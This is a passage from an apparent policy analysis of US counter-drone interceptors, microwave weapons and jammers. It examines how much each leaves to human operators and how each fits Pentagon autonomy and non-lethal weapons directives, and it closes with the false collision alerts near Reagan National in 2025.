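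After the seeker locks on, the interceptor steers by its own measurements. Yanushevsky puts the start of this final phase between tens of seconds and a few seconds before impact. Merops can home on radio signals, radar returns or heat, according to Army Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026).

The time between lock-on and impact depends heavily on the direction of attack. Suppose a Merops flying at 175 mph locks on to a Shahed-136 from 1,000 meters away. It hits the Shahed in about eight seconds if they meet head-on, or about 37 seconds if it chases from behind. An operator who takes ten seconds to judge a target would have time to change their mind only during the chase.

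How late a person can stop the interceptor also depends on its radio link and software. If the link works and the software accepts an abort command after lock-on, the operator can intervene until shortly before impact. If the link fails, the operator can't intervene after that point. Some designs also give the operator little information for deciding whether to abort. Embention, which makes drone autopilots, describes a final phase in which the video doesn't go to a person for a decision because the speeds are too high. An operator who could still abort but had no video would have to rely on radar or a warning from someone else.

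Software can also call off an attack. According to FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a drone with a traditional visual lock continues until it hits the target or loses track of it. The company's newer software keeps checking the quality of the track and the geometry of the attack, and can break off the attack by itself. This could prevent mistakes that show up in those measurements, but not a steady lock on a friendly drone, which would look like a good track.

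IonStrike, an interceptor from DZYNE Technologies that the Army has been testing in Europe, lets the operator break off an attack or redirect the interceptor to another target. Andargachew (2026), in *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, writes that this allows commanders to launch earlier and "preserve decision space." Without this ability, a crew would have to finish checking a target before launch. An interceptor flying at 175 mph takes 64 seconds to cover five kilometers, so a crew that can call it off could launch at a doubtful track and spend most of a minute checking it.

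Crews may approve launches more readily because they expect to be able to call off the attack. If an enemy then jams the link, they no longer can. Commanders could reduce this risk by having the interceptor abandon the attack when it loses contact, but then an enemy could defeat it by jamming. Alternatively, they could let it continue only if the operator had already confirmed the target.

### Lock-on before launch and lock-on after launch

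With lock-on before launch, the seeker has already found the target when the operator fires. For example, a soldier points a shoulder-fired Stinger missile at an aircraft and hears a tone when the seeker detects it. The soldier can check that the seeker is tracking the aircraft they are looking at. The missile therefore starts with the right target, although its seeker can still switch to something else in flight, such as a flare.

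With lock-on after launch, the operator fires before the seeker has found the target, so the crew can attack a drone that is beyond the seeker's range or behind a hill. But the operator chose a symbol on a radar screen, and the interceptor has to match it to an object that its seeker detects perhaps a minute later. If the seeker locks on to a different object, the interceptor attacks a target the operator did not approve.

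Pentagon policy nevertheless counts these munitions as semi-autonomous, the category for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. To qualify, they must be used with procedures that "maximize the probability" that the selected targets are the only ones in the seeker's basket when it activates. The seeker may not be able to tell the selected drone from another one, but it doesn't need to if nothing else is in view.

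A crew can improve the odds by updating the track just before the seeker turns on, keeping friendly aircraft out of the area, or declining to fire at a drone that is close to something else. Turning the seeker on later also helps because it covers a smaller area at shorter range. A seeker with a 20-degree field of view covers a circle about 350 meters across at a distance of 1,000 meters, but only about 105 meters across at 300 meters.

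A smaller circle is also easier for the target to leave. A Shahed-136 flies about 50 meters a second, so ten seconds after the last radar update it could be 500 meters from its reported position. The interceptor can predict the drone's position if the drone flies straight, but not if it turns. Jamming therefore weakens the procedures that keep a munition semi-autonomous, even though jamming is one of the main reasons to give an interceptor its own seeker.

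Laser-guided rockets avoid this problem because they follow a laser spot that must stay on the target throughout the engagement. An operator who notices a mistake can move the laser off the target, though the rocket will still come down somewhere. US forces rely heavily on one of these rockets, the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS). Pettyjohn and Campbell report that in June 2025 the United States diverted a shipment of anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East.

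The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and the Department of Defense gives laser-guided ones as an example. That exclusion is easy to justify when a person holds the laser on the target, but less so if software chooses the drone and aims the laser, since nobody is then guiding the munition by hand. The question may become more pressing as companies put laser-guided rockets on uncrewed aircraft. BAE Systems recently tested a heavy quadcopter carrying three of them at a US Air Force base (Szondy, 2026, *BAE brings multi-shot laser-precision missiles to quadcopter interceptors*).

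A different guidance system would also bring a rocket-sized weapon under the directive. In December 2026, the American company L3Harris announced a test of an interceptor that fits the same size of launcher but homes on targets with a radio-frequency seeker. *New Radio Frequency-Guided Anti-Air Interceptor Fits Into 70mm Rocket Pods* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how the crew will cue it before launch. The crew would no longer have to keep a laser on each target and could turn to the next drone sooner, but they would lose a simple way to steer the weapon away from a mistaken target.

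### When many similar drones share the seeker's view

A swarm can put many possible targets in the basket at once. If drones fly 100 meters apart across the interceptor's path, about ten fit in the 350-meter-wide circle. An infrared seeker may detect ten similar warm engines, with nothing to show which one the operator chose.

If all ten drones are hostile and the operator has approved them as a specific target group, it doesn't matter for policy which one the interceptor hits. The choice may still matter for the defense, because two interceptors could chase the same drone and let another through. If the operator approved only one drone as a target, hitting a nearby drone instead is a mistake, though a fairly harmless one.

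The mistake is much more serious if one of the ten is friendly, such as a returning surveillance drone or another interceptor. A base that launches a dozen interceptors at a swarm puts its own small, fast drones in the same airspace, and the seekers have to avoid those too. Telling friendly drones from hostile ones is hard even for a crew with several sensors, and an interceptor may have only one.

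How much this weakens the semi-autonomous label depends on what "maximize the probability" means. On a loose reading, a crew complies by doing the best it can, even if that gives only a one-in-two chance of hitting the right drone. On a strict reading, the chance must also be high. The Department of Defense gives no figure, but the strict reading fits the rest of the definition better, because under the loose one a weapon could count as engaging only selected targets while regularly engaging others.

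A crew can sometimes avoid the problem by approving the whole swarm as a target, if it is confident that nothing friendly is inside. It can also keep its own drones out of a block of airspace or use interceptors there one at a time. If none of this is possible, a manually flown interceptor or a gun with a clear camera picture may be the better choice.

### What the operator approves in US systems

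The table compares the normal or advertised way of using each weapon. Crews may have stricter orders, and some weapons have other modes.

| System | What the operator approves | What the machine decides | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote Block 2 | The target and the launch | Its course and final homing | In flight, if the crew can make it self-destruct |
| Merops | The launch, or the whole flight if a pilot steers | Final homing, unless a pilot steers | In flight, if the link works |
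| IonStrike | The target, the launch and any new target | Final homing | In flight, if the link works |
| Laser-guided rocket | The target, the launch and where the laser points | How to steer to the laser spot | In flight, by moving the laser |
| Anvil | The target and the final attack | The approach and the collision course | Shortly before impact |
| Roadrunner | The launch and the attack | Its course and final homing | In flight, if the link works |
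| SMASH rifle sight | The target, by marking it and holding the trigger | The moment to fire | Before the bullet leaves the barrel |
| Bullfrog turret | The shot | Detection, tracking and aim | Before the burst, or partway through it |

The Coyote has the longest US combat record of the interceptor drones in the table, with 170 kills according to TWZ's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*. The Army chose a version with an advanced seeker, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army asks RTX Raytheon to build counter-UAV missile system*. Roaten's *US Army details acquisition plans for Coyote C-UAS capability* reports plans to have Raytheon build 6,000 of the kinetic version by 2029. The soldiers who operate the Coyote's parent system belong to the Army's air defense branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter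 Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025). They are therefore more likely than other soldiers to have trained in identifying aircraft.

*Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Merops took 142 days to become a program of record, meaning an established program with its own budget. According to *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026), the United States had sent thousands of the drones to the Middle East by March 2026. Army Recognition quotes NATO as saying that Merops can pursue targets "autonomously," and Army Times describes a demonstration in which it located and engaged targets autonomously.

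Neither account shows that Merops attacks without human approval. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* describes a crew of four (a commander, a pilot and two technicians) and says the pilot can fly the interceptor entirely by remote control. That suggests people choose when to launch and at what, and that "autonomously" refers to the flight. The same article mentions interception rates of up to 95 percent against Shahed-type drones, but even if correct, that figure doesn't measure how often Merops attacks the wrong drone.

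The word "autonomous" is just as ambiguous for Guardian 3, which the company calls fully autonomous. Terrill reports that it launches as soon as a radar detects a threat. Under Pentagon policy, the system is autonomous if no person approves the launch, but it could be semi-autonomous if an operator picks the track first.

The Army has described IonStrike's controls in more detail, but it was still testing them in May 2026. An assessment planned for that summer was to cover, among other questions, whether soldiers could redirect the interceptor in flight. The test launcher held four interceptors, and the brigade was working with the company on one that holds twelve. If one operator had twelve in the air and needed ten seconds to check each target, checking them all would take two minutes, which might not leave time to abort an interceptor heading for a friendly aircraft.

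Joint Interagency Task Force 401 has also bought interceptors for use in the United States. In January 2026 it signed a $5.2 million agreement for the Bumblebee V2, from the company that makes Merops, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*. Hepburn says the purchase supports the military's mission on the southern border. Patrolling open country there might not count as defending an installation, so it would matter whether an operator selects each target.

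Public evidence on the other four systems comes mainly from their manufacturers, and it doesn't show how US crews use them in late 2026. Anduril's Anvil is a quadcopter that flies to a drone and rams it. Anduril says the operator confirms the target on video from the Anvil, which is better evidence than a radar symbol. The company's jet-powered Roadrunner can return and land if it isn't needed, so a crew can launch it early without necessarily using it up.

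A soldier using the Israeli-made SMASH sight marks a drone and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when its computer predicts a hit. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the soldier chooses the target and only the timing is automatic. The bullet is unguided, so it can't turn toward a different drone.

Bullfrog, a machine-gun turret from the American company Allen Control Systems, finds and tracks drones with cameras and aims by itself. The company says the turret waits for a person to approve the shot but could work without approval. If the military bought it with an automatic mode, the directive would treat it like the Phalanx, even if crews approved every shot.

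### Whether changing targets in flight counts as selecting them

Suppose an operator sends an interceptor after one drone, but a gun destroys that drone first. The interceptor still has fuel and could attack another. If the operator picks the new target, as IonStrike allows, the weapon remains semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. An interceptor that picks the next drone itself is harder to classify.

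Raytheon's Coyote Block 3NK raises the question of what an operator must authorize, because it can attack several drones in one flight. Its non-kinetic effect doesn't destroy the interceptor, which can loiter between attacks, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests reusable Coyote 3NK interceptor to counter drone swarms*. In February 2026, Unmanned Systems Technology's *Raytheon Successfully Intercepts Multiple Drone Swarms with Recoverable Coyote Variant* reported a successful test. Raytheon declined to tell Janes which technologies the interceptor uses, and it's unclear from the published accounts whether an operator approved each drone, a whole swarm or only the launch.

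A weapon that chooses which drone in a swarm to attack next is arguably semi-autonomous if an operator has identified the swarm. Target selection is defined as identifying an individual target "or a specific group of targets" for engagement, so the operator has already selected the whole swarm. Semi-autonomous weapons may also prioritize the targets an operator has selected, and choosing the next drone looks like prioritizing. Requiring a new approval each time would add delay but little judgment, since the operator has already decided to stop them all.

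The objection to approving targets as a group is that the group can change after the operator approves it. New drones may join the swarm, others may leave, and a friendly interceptor may fly through the middle. An interceptor that moves to its third target two minutes after launch has to determine whether that object still belongs to the group. It is then selecting what to attack, and the operator may never have seen the object.

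Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, is an easier case. According to Just Security, operators selected the target groups on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritize targets after losing their radio link. Parked aircraft mostly stay where they are, so the drones are likely to find the group that the operator approved, whereas an interceptor sent after a swarm in flight may not. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and attacks them, is at the other extreme. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous. An interceptor that searched for any Shahed would be too, because its operator, like the Harpy's, would have chosen a type of target rather than particular ones.

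The argument for semi-autonomous status is convincing when ground radar has tracked every drone in the swarm since the approval and sends those tracks to the interceptor, because the crew could have listed each permitted target before launch. The argument is much weaker when the interceptor relies on its own seeker to determine what belongs to the swarm, and autonomous is then the safer classification.

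The label may not decide whether the Block 3NK needs a senior Pentagon review, since an autonomous version might fall under the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force or the one for local defense. The label matters more for a reusable interceptor that patrols far from a base and attacks with explosives or by ramming. It also affects the crew's orders. Under a "weapons tight" order, an operator who approved only the first drone has not yet identified the second as hostile.

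## Microwave weapons that affect everything in the beam

One pulse from a high-power microwave weapon can disable every drone in its beam, so the weapon doesn't have to target the drones in a swarm one at a time. The pulse can also disable friendly drones in the beam. The crew has to decide where to point the weapon, when to fire it and which directions to keep clear.

### How a microwave pulse disables a drone

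Wires and circuit boards inside a drone pick up some of the pulse's radio energy as electric current. A weak current may make the flight computer restart, while a strong one can burn out components. A 2023 Government Accountability Office report, quoted in Popular Science's *The Air Force used microwave energy to take down a drone swarm*, lists circuit boards, power systems and sensors among the parts at risk. Because the pulse acts on the electronics directly, it can stop a drone that has no radio link to jam.

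Microwave energy spreads out as it travels, so at twice the distance, each square meter receives a quarter of the power. Shielding can matter as much as distance. If a metal case lets in only a hundredth of the power, a drone 100 meters away is about as hard to disable as an unshielded one a kilometer away.

A crew can't assume that a pulse will stop everything it reaches, because a well-shielded attack drone might keep flying while a cheap friendly quadcopter beside it falls.

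### How much sky the beam covers

In Compliance's *Air Force Unveils New Microwave Weapon Named ‘Thor’ That Can Kill Drones* quotes a comparison of the Air Force's weapon to a flashlight that takes down anything within its cone. Simple geometry gives the width of such a cone:

**Beam width = 2 × distance × tan(half the beam angle)**

If the beam spreads at an assumed angle of 10 degrees, it is 87 meters wide at 500 meters and 350 meters wide at two kilometers. Two kilometers is the maximum range of the Army's newest microwave weapon, according to Militarnyi's *US Army Orders New Microwave Drone-Defense Systems for $43.5M*. At that range the beam covers 16 times the area it covers at 500 meters, with a sixteenth of the power on each square meter.

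A circle that wide could hold an entire swarm and any friendly drones flying near it. The beam also continues past the swarm, so a helicopter two kilometers behind the drones would receive a quarter of the power that reached them. That may be too little to do harm, but a crew would need test data on that helicopter to be sure.

Firing at a low drone can put objects on the ground in the beam. A drone flying at 100 feet and two kilometers away is less than one degree above the horizon. If the crew centered the beam on it, about 40 percent of the beam's height would point below the horizon, toward any vehicles, radios or houses in between. The crew could aim higher, but the drone would then be near the edge of the beam, where the power is lower.

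### Deciding where to point and when to fire

A pulse that hits many drones needs only one approval, so the number of drones creates much less pressure for automatic fire. If the swarm splits up, the operator has to turn the antenna and fire a separate pulse at each group.

The operator also has to judge everything in the cone before firing. Under a "weapons tight" order, a single unidentified track in the swarm is a reason to wait. The crew can wait because the pulse arrives almost instantly, but the weapon's short range limits how long. A quadcopter at 40 mph covers two kilometers in nearly two minutes, and a Shahed-136 does so in about 39 seconds.

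Software can prevent some mistakes. Andy Lowery, chief executive of Epirus, said the firing software for the company's Leonidas microwave weapon has "all kinds of lockout, keep out zones," according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps awards Epirus $11M for high-powered microwave program, company says* (2026). A no-fire zone for a gun may be a block of airspace, but for a microwave weapon it is safer to block every direction that passes through the protected airspace, since the operator can't make the beam stop short of it.

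A fixed zone doesn't protect a friendly drone that leaves it. Before firing, a crew could call its own drones back or send them to an agreed sector, check with the control tower, and confirm that the software shows both. These steps take time, so a base would do better to agree on the sectors before an attack.

The US military is still working out such procedures. Brigadier General Ross said his task force needs tactics for using these weapons "in a way that doesn't impede the critical functions of that base" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push*).

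### Tests of the Air Force's THOR

The Air Force built the Tactical High-power Operational Responder, or THOR, to defend air bases. It fits in a 20-foot shipping container, and a crew can set it up in three hours. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet, THOR cost about $18 million to develop and runs from a wall plug.

Newly trained operators achieved "almost 90% effectiveness" with THOR in a 2021 field assessment, the weapon's deputy program manager said in Route Fifty's *AF’s counter-drone tech nears completion* (2021). This is useful evidence because the operators had not designed the weapon. But the figure comes from the program itself, and its meaning depends on how many drones flew and how far away they were.

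On April 5, 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory flew "numerous drones" at THOR at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico to simulate a swarm attack. *AFRL conducts swarm technology demonstration* (Rogers, 2023) reports that THOR brought down the drones, which were of types it had never faced before. A test engineer aimed the weapon, so a person chose which part of the sky to hit.

### The 49-drone demonstration

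Epirus tested Leonidas against 61 drones at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on August 26, 2025, in front of US officials and representatives of nine allied countries. All 61 fell, according to Epirus (2025). The company used its first-generation hardware, from 2022, in five scenarios:

| Scenario | Drones | What Leonidas did |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups from opposite directions | 6 | Disabled one group, then turned to the other |
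| Two drones close together | 2 | Disabled the one an audience member chose, then the other |
| One drone over a safe zone | 1 | Dropped it inside an area set in advance |
| Three drones at different distances | 3 | Disabled all three at once |
| Swarm of two drone types | 49 | Disabled all 49 with one pulse |

The second scenario matters most for friendly drones because it shows that an operator can sometimes spare a drone next to the target. Epirus credits the result to precisely controlled waveforms but did not publish the gap between the two drones or their distance from the weapon. At 500 meters, a 10-degree beam centered on one drone would reach any other within about 44 meters of it, so sparing a closer drone would require a narrower beam or a carefully chosen power level. Neither would help much if the friendly drone were in the middle of a swarm.

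The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A single pulse hit all 49 drones in the finale, so they count as one trial, and the whole event contained only about seven separate engagements. Even if conditions were the same each time, seven successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 35 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Epirus also chose the conditions and arranged the event for spectators. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) confirms that all 49 quadcopters came down at once, and its reporters were the only outside media there. Their account is strong evidence that the weapon can stop a swarm of small drones, but it provides little evidence of how the weapon would perform against shielded drones or at a base full of friendly electronics.

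### Army and Marine Corps versions

The Army bought four prototypes based on Leonidas and calls them the Integrated Fires Protection Capability High-Power Microwave. In spring 2024, it tested them against single drones and swarms flying increasingly complex patterns, and soldiers from the unit due to receive the weapon took part, according to Defense and Munitions. In April 2025, soldiers fired one at a swarm during an exercise in the Philippines. Army Recognition's *US Army Demonstrates Epirus Leonidas Electromagnetic Weapon to Neutralize 49 Drones Simultaneously* reports that another Army system detected and tracked the drones, and that the microwave weapon disabled the targets that system had identified. The microwave weapon therefore depended on the other system's tracks for aiming.

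In July 2025 Epirus announced a $43.55 million order for two second-generation systems. The Army is also testing its own microwave weapon, the Honey Badger, according to *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (Rozouvan, 2026).

The government has published few detailed results. The Pentagon's former counter-drone office tried microwave weapons from Epirus, Leonardo DRS and Raytheon at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with "varying degrees of success," according to Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems*. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where operators fired an Army prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones and brought down all of them. The demonstration took place during a visit by Hegseth, so it probably wasn't designed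 to find the weapon's limits.

Pettyjohn and Campbell consider microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. They also warn that the Pentagon's testing creates false confidence because it often relies on unrealistic copies of enemy drones and "low-fidelity tests of electromagnetic weapons." A real attack drone may have different wiring and shielding from the quadcopter used in its place, and those details determine whether a microwave weapon disables it.

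The Marine Corps received a smaller version of Leonidas in 2025 and sent it to a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, for evaluation. In August 2026 the Corps ordered a vehicle-mounted successor called HAVOC for $11 million. Epirus expects to deliver it in the second quarter of 2027 (Sanchez, 2026, *Epirus announces new contract with US Marine Corps*). Lowery recommends it for short-range use against swarms of 10 to 50 of the smallest drones, so it is a poor substitute for the guns and interceptors that stop a Shahed.

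### Deployments in 2026

Lowery told DefenseScoop that the Army had used a version of the weapon in three operational assessments in the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the weapon has been used against an enemy drone.

In October 2026 the Pentagon picked Leonidas and three lasers for a year-long trial at bases in the United States. Service members will run and maintain the weapons themselves. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the announcement did not specify which weapons would go to which bases. The task force named five bases in May, but in August Ross gave reporters a list of four, one of which was not on the May list. The task force also planned a competition between directed-energy weapons at Yuma in December.

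*Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration found that one laser weapon poses minimal risk to air traffic. That finding doesn't apply to Leonidas, because a laser heats one spot, while a microwave beam may be hundreds of meters wide by the time it reaches an airliner's altitude.

### Whether a microwave weapon counts as non-lethal

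A microwave weapon could fire unsupervised without senior review if it fell under the exemption for "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets," which requires compliance with Directive 3000.03E. Microwaves are clearly non-kinetic and drones clearly materiel, so the difficult question is whether the weapon counts as "non-lethal."

Department of Defense Directive 3000.03E, *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), defines non-lethal weapons as those explicitly designed to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage. It accepts some risk of all three. A weapon made to switch off small drones seems to fit this definition. Liang (2012), in *Non-Lethal Book*, reports a precedent, an earlier Pentagon effort to find microwave equipment for non-lethal use against materiel.

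Under the definition, non-lethal weapons are also "intended to have reversible effects," meaning that the target can work again. Accounts differ on whether HAVOC's effects are reversible. DefenseScoop writes that microwaves "fry" a drone's components, while Breaking Defense's *Epirus secures $11 million Marine Corps contract for HAVOC system* says HAVOC incapacitates electronics "temporarily." Even a temporary effect can destroy a drone in flight. A car whose engine computer fails rolls to a stop and may start again, but a quadcopter that loses power at 100 meters hits the ground at up to about 100 mph.

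Officials could answer that the directive elsewhere calls only for "relatively reversible" effects and measures recovery by time and effort. They could also argue that the pulse itself does no lasting harm and that the fall causes the damage, but that argument is weak when the purpose is to make the drone crash. The exemption is easier to defend if the pulse makes the drone land or hover, or if officials read "reversible" as an aim rather than a strict condition.

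Microwave weapons could also endanger people on the ground. Ignoring air resistance, a disabled quadcopter that had been flying at 40 mph and 100 meters up would travel about 80 meters forward before it landed, so the safe zone has to lie ahead of where the pulse hits. A fixed-wing drone could glide farther, and its warhead might explode on landing. The beam might also disrupt the electronics in a pacemaker or insulin pump, and according to the GAO report, microwaves can pass through solid objects. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3200.19* (2012) requires developers to assess how non-lethal weapons aimed at equipment might injure people, though it doesn't require non-lethal weapons to be free of risk. Published accounts of the THOR and Leonidas tests don't report effects on medical devices.

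Disabling a helicopter's controls could kill everyone on board. Doing so by mistake would not automatically make the weapon lethal under the directive, because the definition depends on design and primary use. But a commander who planned to use the weapon against crewed aircraft could hardly claim the exemption.

Epirus's marketing calls its product "weaponized electromagnetic interference," and Directive 3000.03E excludes certain electronic warfare capabilities, including electromagnetic interference and jamming. If officials took the label literally, the weapon would fall outside the directive they must follow under the exemption. The exclusion probably covers only ordinary electronic warfare, since the list doesn't name directed-energy weapons.

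The exemption plausibly covers a microwave weapon that guards empty ground against small drones. The argument for it is much less convincing if the weapon brings down explosive drones near people. At a crewed base with a supervising operator, the local-defense exemption could cover the weapon even if this one does not.

HAVOC could make the question more pressing, since the Marines will be able to mount it on uncrewed vehicles. Epirus (2026) calls it "autonomy-enabled," but the program's full name refers to an "autonomous vehicle," so "autonomy-enabled" may describe how the vehicle drives rather than how the weapon fires. If the Marines let the weapon choose where to point and when to fire without supervision, officials would have to record why they considered it non-lethal or send it for senior review.

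## Automated jamming, spoofing and takeover of drones

A jammer interferes with a drone's radio signals but leaves its circuits intact, so its effects are more plausibly reversible than those of a microwave weapon. Spoofing and takeover also work through the drone's radio receivers. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes jamming as blocking or interfering with a signal, spoofing as modifying it, and hacking (the usual route to a takeover) as gaining access to the drone's communications.

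### What the drone does next

A ruling by the FCC (2026), which regulates civilian radio in the United States, describes jammers that "interfere with a drone operator's wireless control over the drone." How the drone responds depends on its programming. Many commercial models hover for a while and then land or fly back to their takeoff point. A drone on a stored route may continue along it, and one without a backup program may drift or crash. If the crew has jammed a friendly drone by mistake, its pilot may regain control when the jammer is switched off, provided the drone is still flying.

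A crew can also jam the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate. A quadcopter that loses its position may drift with the wind, and a 15 mph wind would carry it two and a half miles in ten minutes. Larger drones often have motion sensors that let them keep navigating, but with a growing position error. An attack drone could then miss a military base and hit a neighboring town. A drone usually needs navigation to fly home too, so jamming its control and satellite signals at once can disable its safest automatic response.

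Spoofing feeds the drone false navigation signals. Its autopilot calculates the wrong position and steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, which may take the drone away from the base, down to the ground or into a building. Once the spoofing stops, the drone can work out its true position from real satellite signals, but by then it may be far off course. Spoofing can also be harder to notice than jamming, because a spoofed receiver may report a wrong position as if it were right, while a jammed one typically reports that it has no position.

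In a takeover, the defender's commands replace the pilot's. Taking over a friendly drone is the easiest mistake to undo, because the defender can land it undamaged and return it. But a takeover tool works only on control links that its makers have learned to imitate.

### Why these methods are easier to automate

Jamming the wrong drone for five seconds may do no lasting harm, whereas a land-based Phalanx would fire 250 to 375 rounds in that time. Jamming also uses no ammunition, so a false alarm doesn't leave the base with fewer shots for the next attack. Automatic jamming can start at once, which matters when someone launches a quadcopter too close to a base for a person to have time to approve a response.

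Pentagon policy is also more permissive here. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force seems to let a jammer run unsupervised.

However, applying that exemption to jammers is awkward because officials would have to find that a jammer complies with Directive 3000.03E, a non-lethal weapons policy that excludes jamming. The Department of Defense also excludes electromagnetic "deception" and "intrusion," which sound much like spoofing and takeover. FAS's *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* also says the directive does not apply to electronic warfare or cyber operations.

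Officials could reasonably conclude that a jammer complies with the non-lethal weapons policy because that policy sets no requirements for it. A stricter official might say that a weapon outside the policy can't use an exemption that requires compliance with it. The first reading is more convincing, since the 2012 autonomy policy gave electronic attack as an example of exempt force and Horowitz denied that the 2023 revision was a major change. Even on the stricter reading, a supervised jammer at a crewed base could qualify for the local-defense exemption.

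### Whether a takeover tool is a weapon or a cyber capability

Takeover tools may fall outside Directive 3000.09, because the Department of Defense excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from it. A takeover tool transmits radio signals, as a jammer does, but it works by getting into the drone's communications, as a hacker would. The Congressional Research Service lists the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, among the laws that counter-drone methods may conflict with.

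| How officials classify the tool | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Does unsupervised use need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace capability | No | No |
| Weapon within the non-lethal exemption | Yes | No |
| Weapon outside that exemption | Yes | Yes |

Systems in the first two rows do not need senior review. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements, but a cyber capability does not have to. The military has separate rules for cyber operations, which may be stricter in some respects.

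The directive doesn't specify whether a takeover tool counts as a weapon or falls under the cyber exclusion. Treating it as a weapon seems safer when a base crew uses it against an aircraft in flight, because a failed takeover, like jamming, can cause a crash. A tool that only reads a drone's signals to find its pilot fits the cyber exclusion better, or may not be a weapon at all.

### What operators still approve

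The Pentagon has published little about which of its jammers can transmit without a person's approval. With a handheld jammer such as the Dronebuster, the soldier makes every decision. Larger systems connect a jammer to radars and command software, which could in principle switch it on when a tracked object meets set conditions. In Northrop's Advanced Battle Manager, an operator switches the jammer on with a click.

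In July 2019, Marines aboard the assault ship USS Boxer used a vehicle-mounted jammer against an Iranian drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said the drone had come within about 1,000 yards and ignored several calls to stand down. On that account, people had time to warn the drone's operators and judge the threat before jamming it. Iran denied losing a drone.

Official rules are clearer about police. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025, lets trained state and local officers act against drones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a July 2026 rule requires officers to determine that a credible threat exists before they act, and to respond proportionately. A designated official must also sign a plan for the operation. Prisons and other sites with continuing operations can use a standing plan for up to 365 days.

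A standing plan resembles a commander's order to use an automatic mode, but the officer must still judge the threat. A police jammer that transmitted by itself would be hard to reconcile with that duty, while a military jammer that did so might not even need senior review.

### How much lower the risk is

A mistaken jamming signal is usually less dangerous than mistaken gunfire, but it can affect many more people. It may disrupt any receiver within range that uses the same frequencies. Like a microwave beam, the signal is stronger at close range, so it may affect a nearby friendly drone more than an enemy drone farther away. A directional antenna avoids disrupting receivers to the side, but not those between the antenna and the target.

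An automatic jammer, though supposedly harmless, may also disrupt the base's own interceptors. If it used an overlapping frequency, it could cut the link to an IonStrike just as the operator tried to call it off, and the crew would lose control of an explosive weapon.

Jamming can also disrupt emergency communications because some drones use the same frequencies as phones and wireless networks. Blocking a cellular frequency to stop a drone could prevent someone nearby from calling 911, and the operator would not see this on a radar screen. A rule against jamming emergency frequencies would help, but the system would be unable to jam drones that use them.

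Methods described as "non-lethal" can still cause harm because the crew can't choose exactly where a falling drone lands, as is also true of microwave weapons. That risk may be acceptable over empty desert, but over a base housing area, a camera drone might do more damage by falling than it would have done by passing overhead.

Automation can also turn a small risk per use into a large overall risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jammer responds to 100 tracks a day and is wrong about one in a hundred. It would jam the wrong object about 365 times a year. If one in 500 of those mistakes caused a serious accident, the base could expect an accident about every 16 months. A low risk per mistake therefore isn't enough to justify leaving a jammer on automatic all year.

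### The false collision alerts near Reagan National

In early March 2025, pilots near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, received urgent warnings about aircraft that weren't there. The warnings came from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the airport, killing 67 people.

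A U.S. House of Representatives (2025) letter from two senior Democrats, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, gives the most detailed account, based on briefings by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Commercial and Coast Guard aircraft received ten false instructions to avoid a collision, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The FAA analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system for certain frequencies, with filters to keep its signal out of neighboring bands. The FAA found that the Secret Service had operated the system outside those limits and had not notified the FAA.

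Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Navy as well. According to FlightGlobal, he told a Senate hearing that the Navy had apparently used the same band as the collision-avoidance system, although the FAA had warned both the Navy and the Secret Service against it. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct." Fortune (2025) also reported Cruz's account of the warning. But the Secret Service denied doing any such testing on March 1, the date Cruz gave, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

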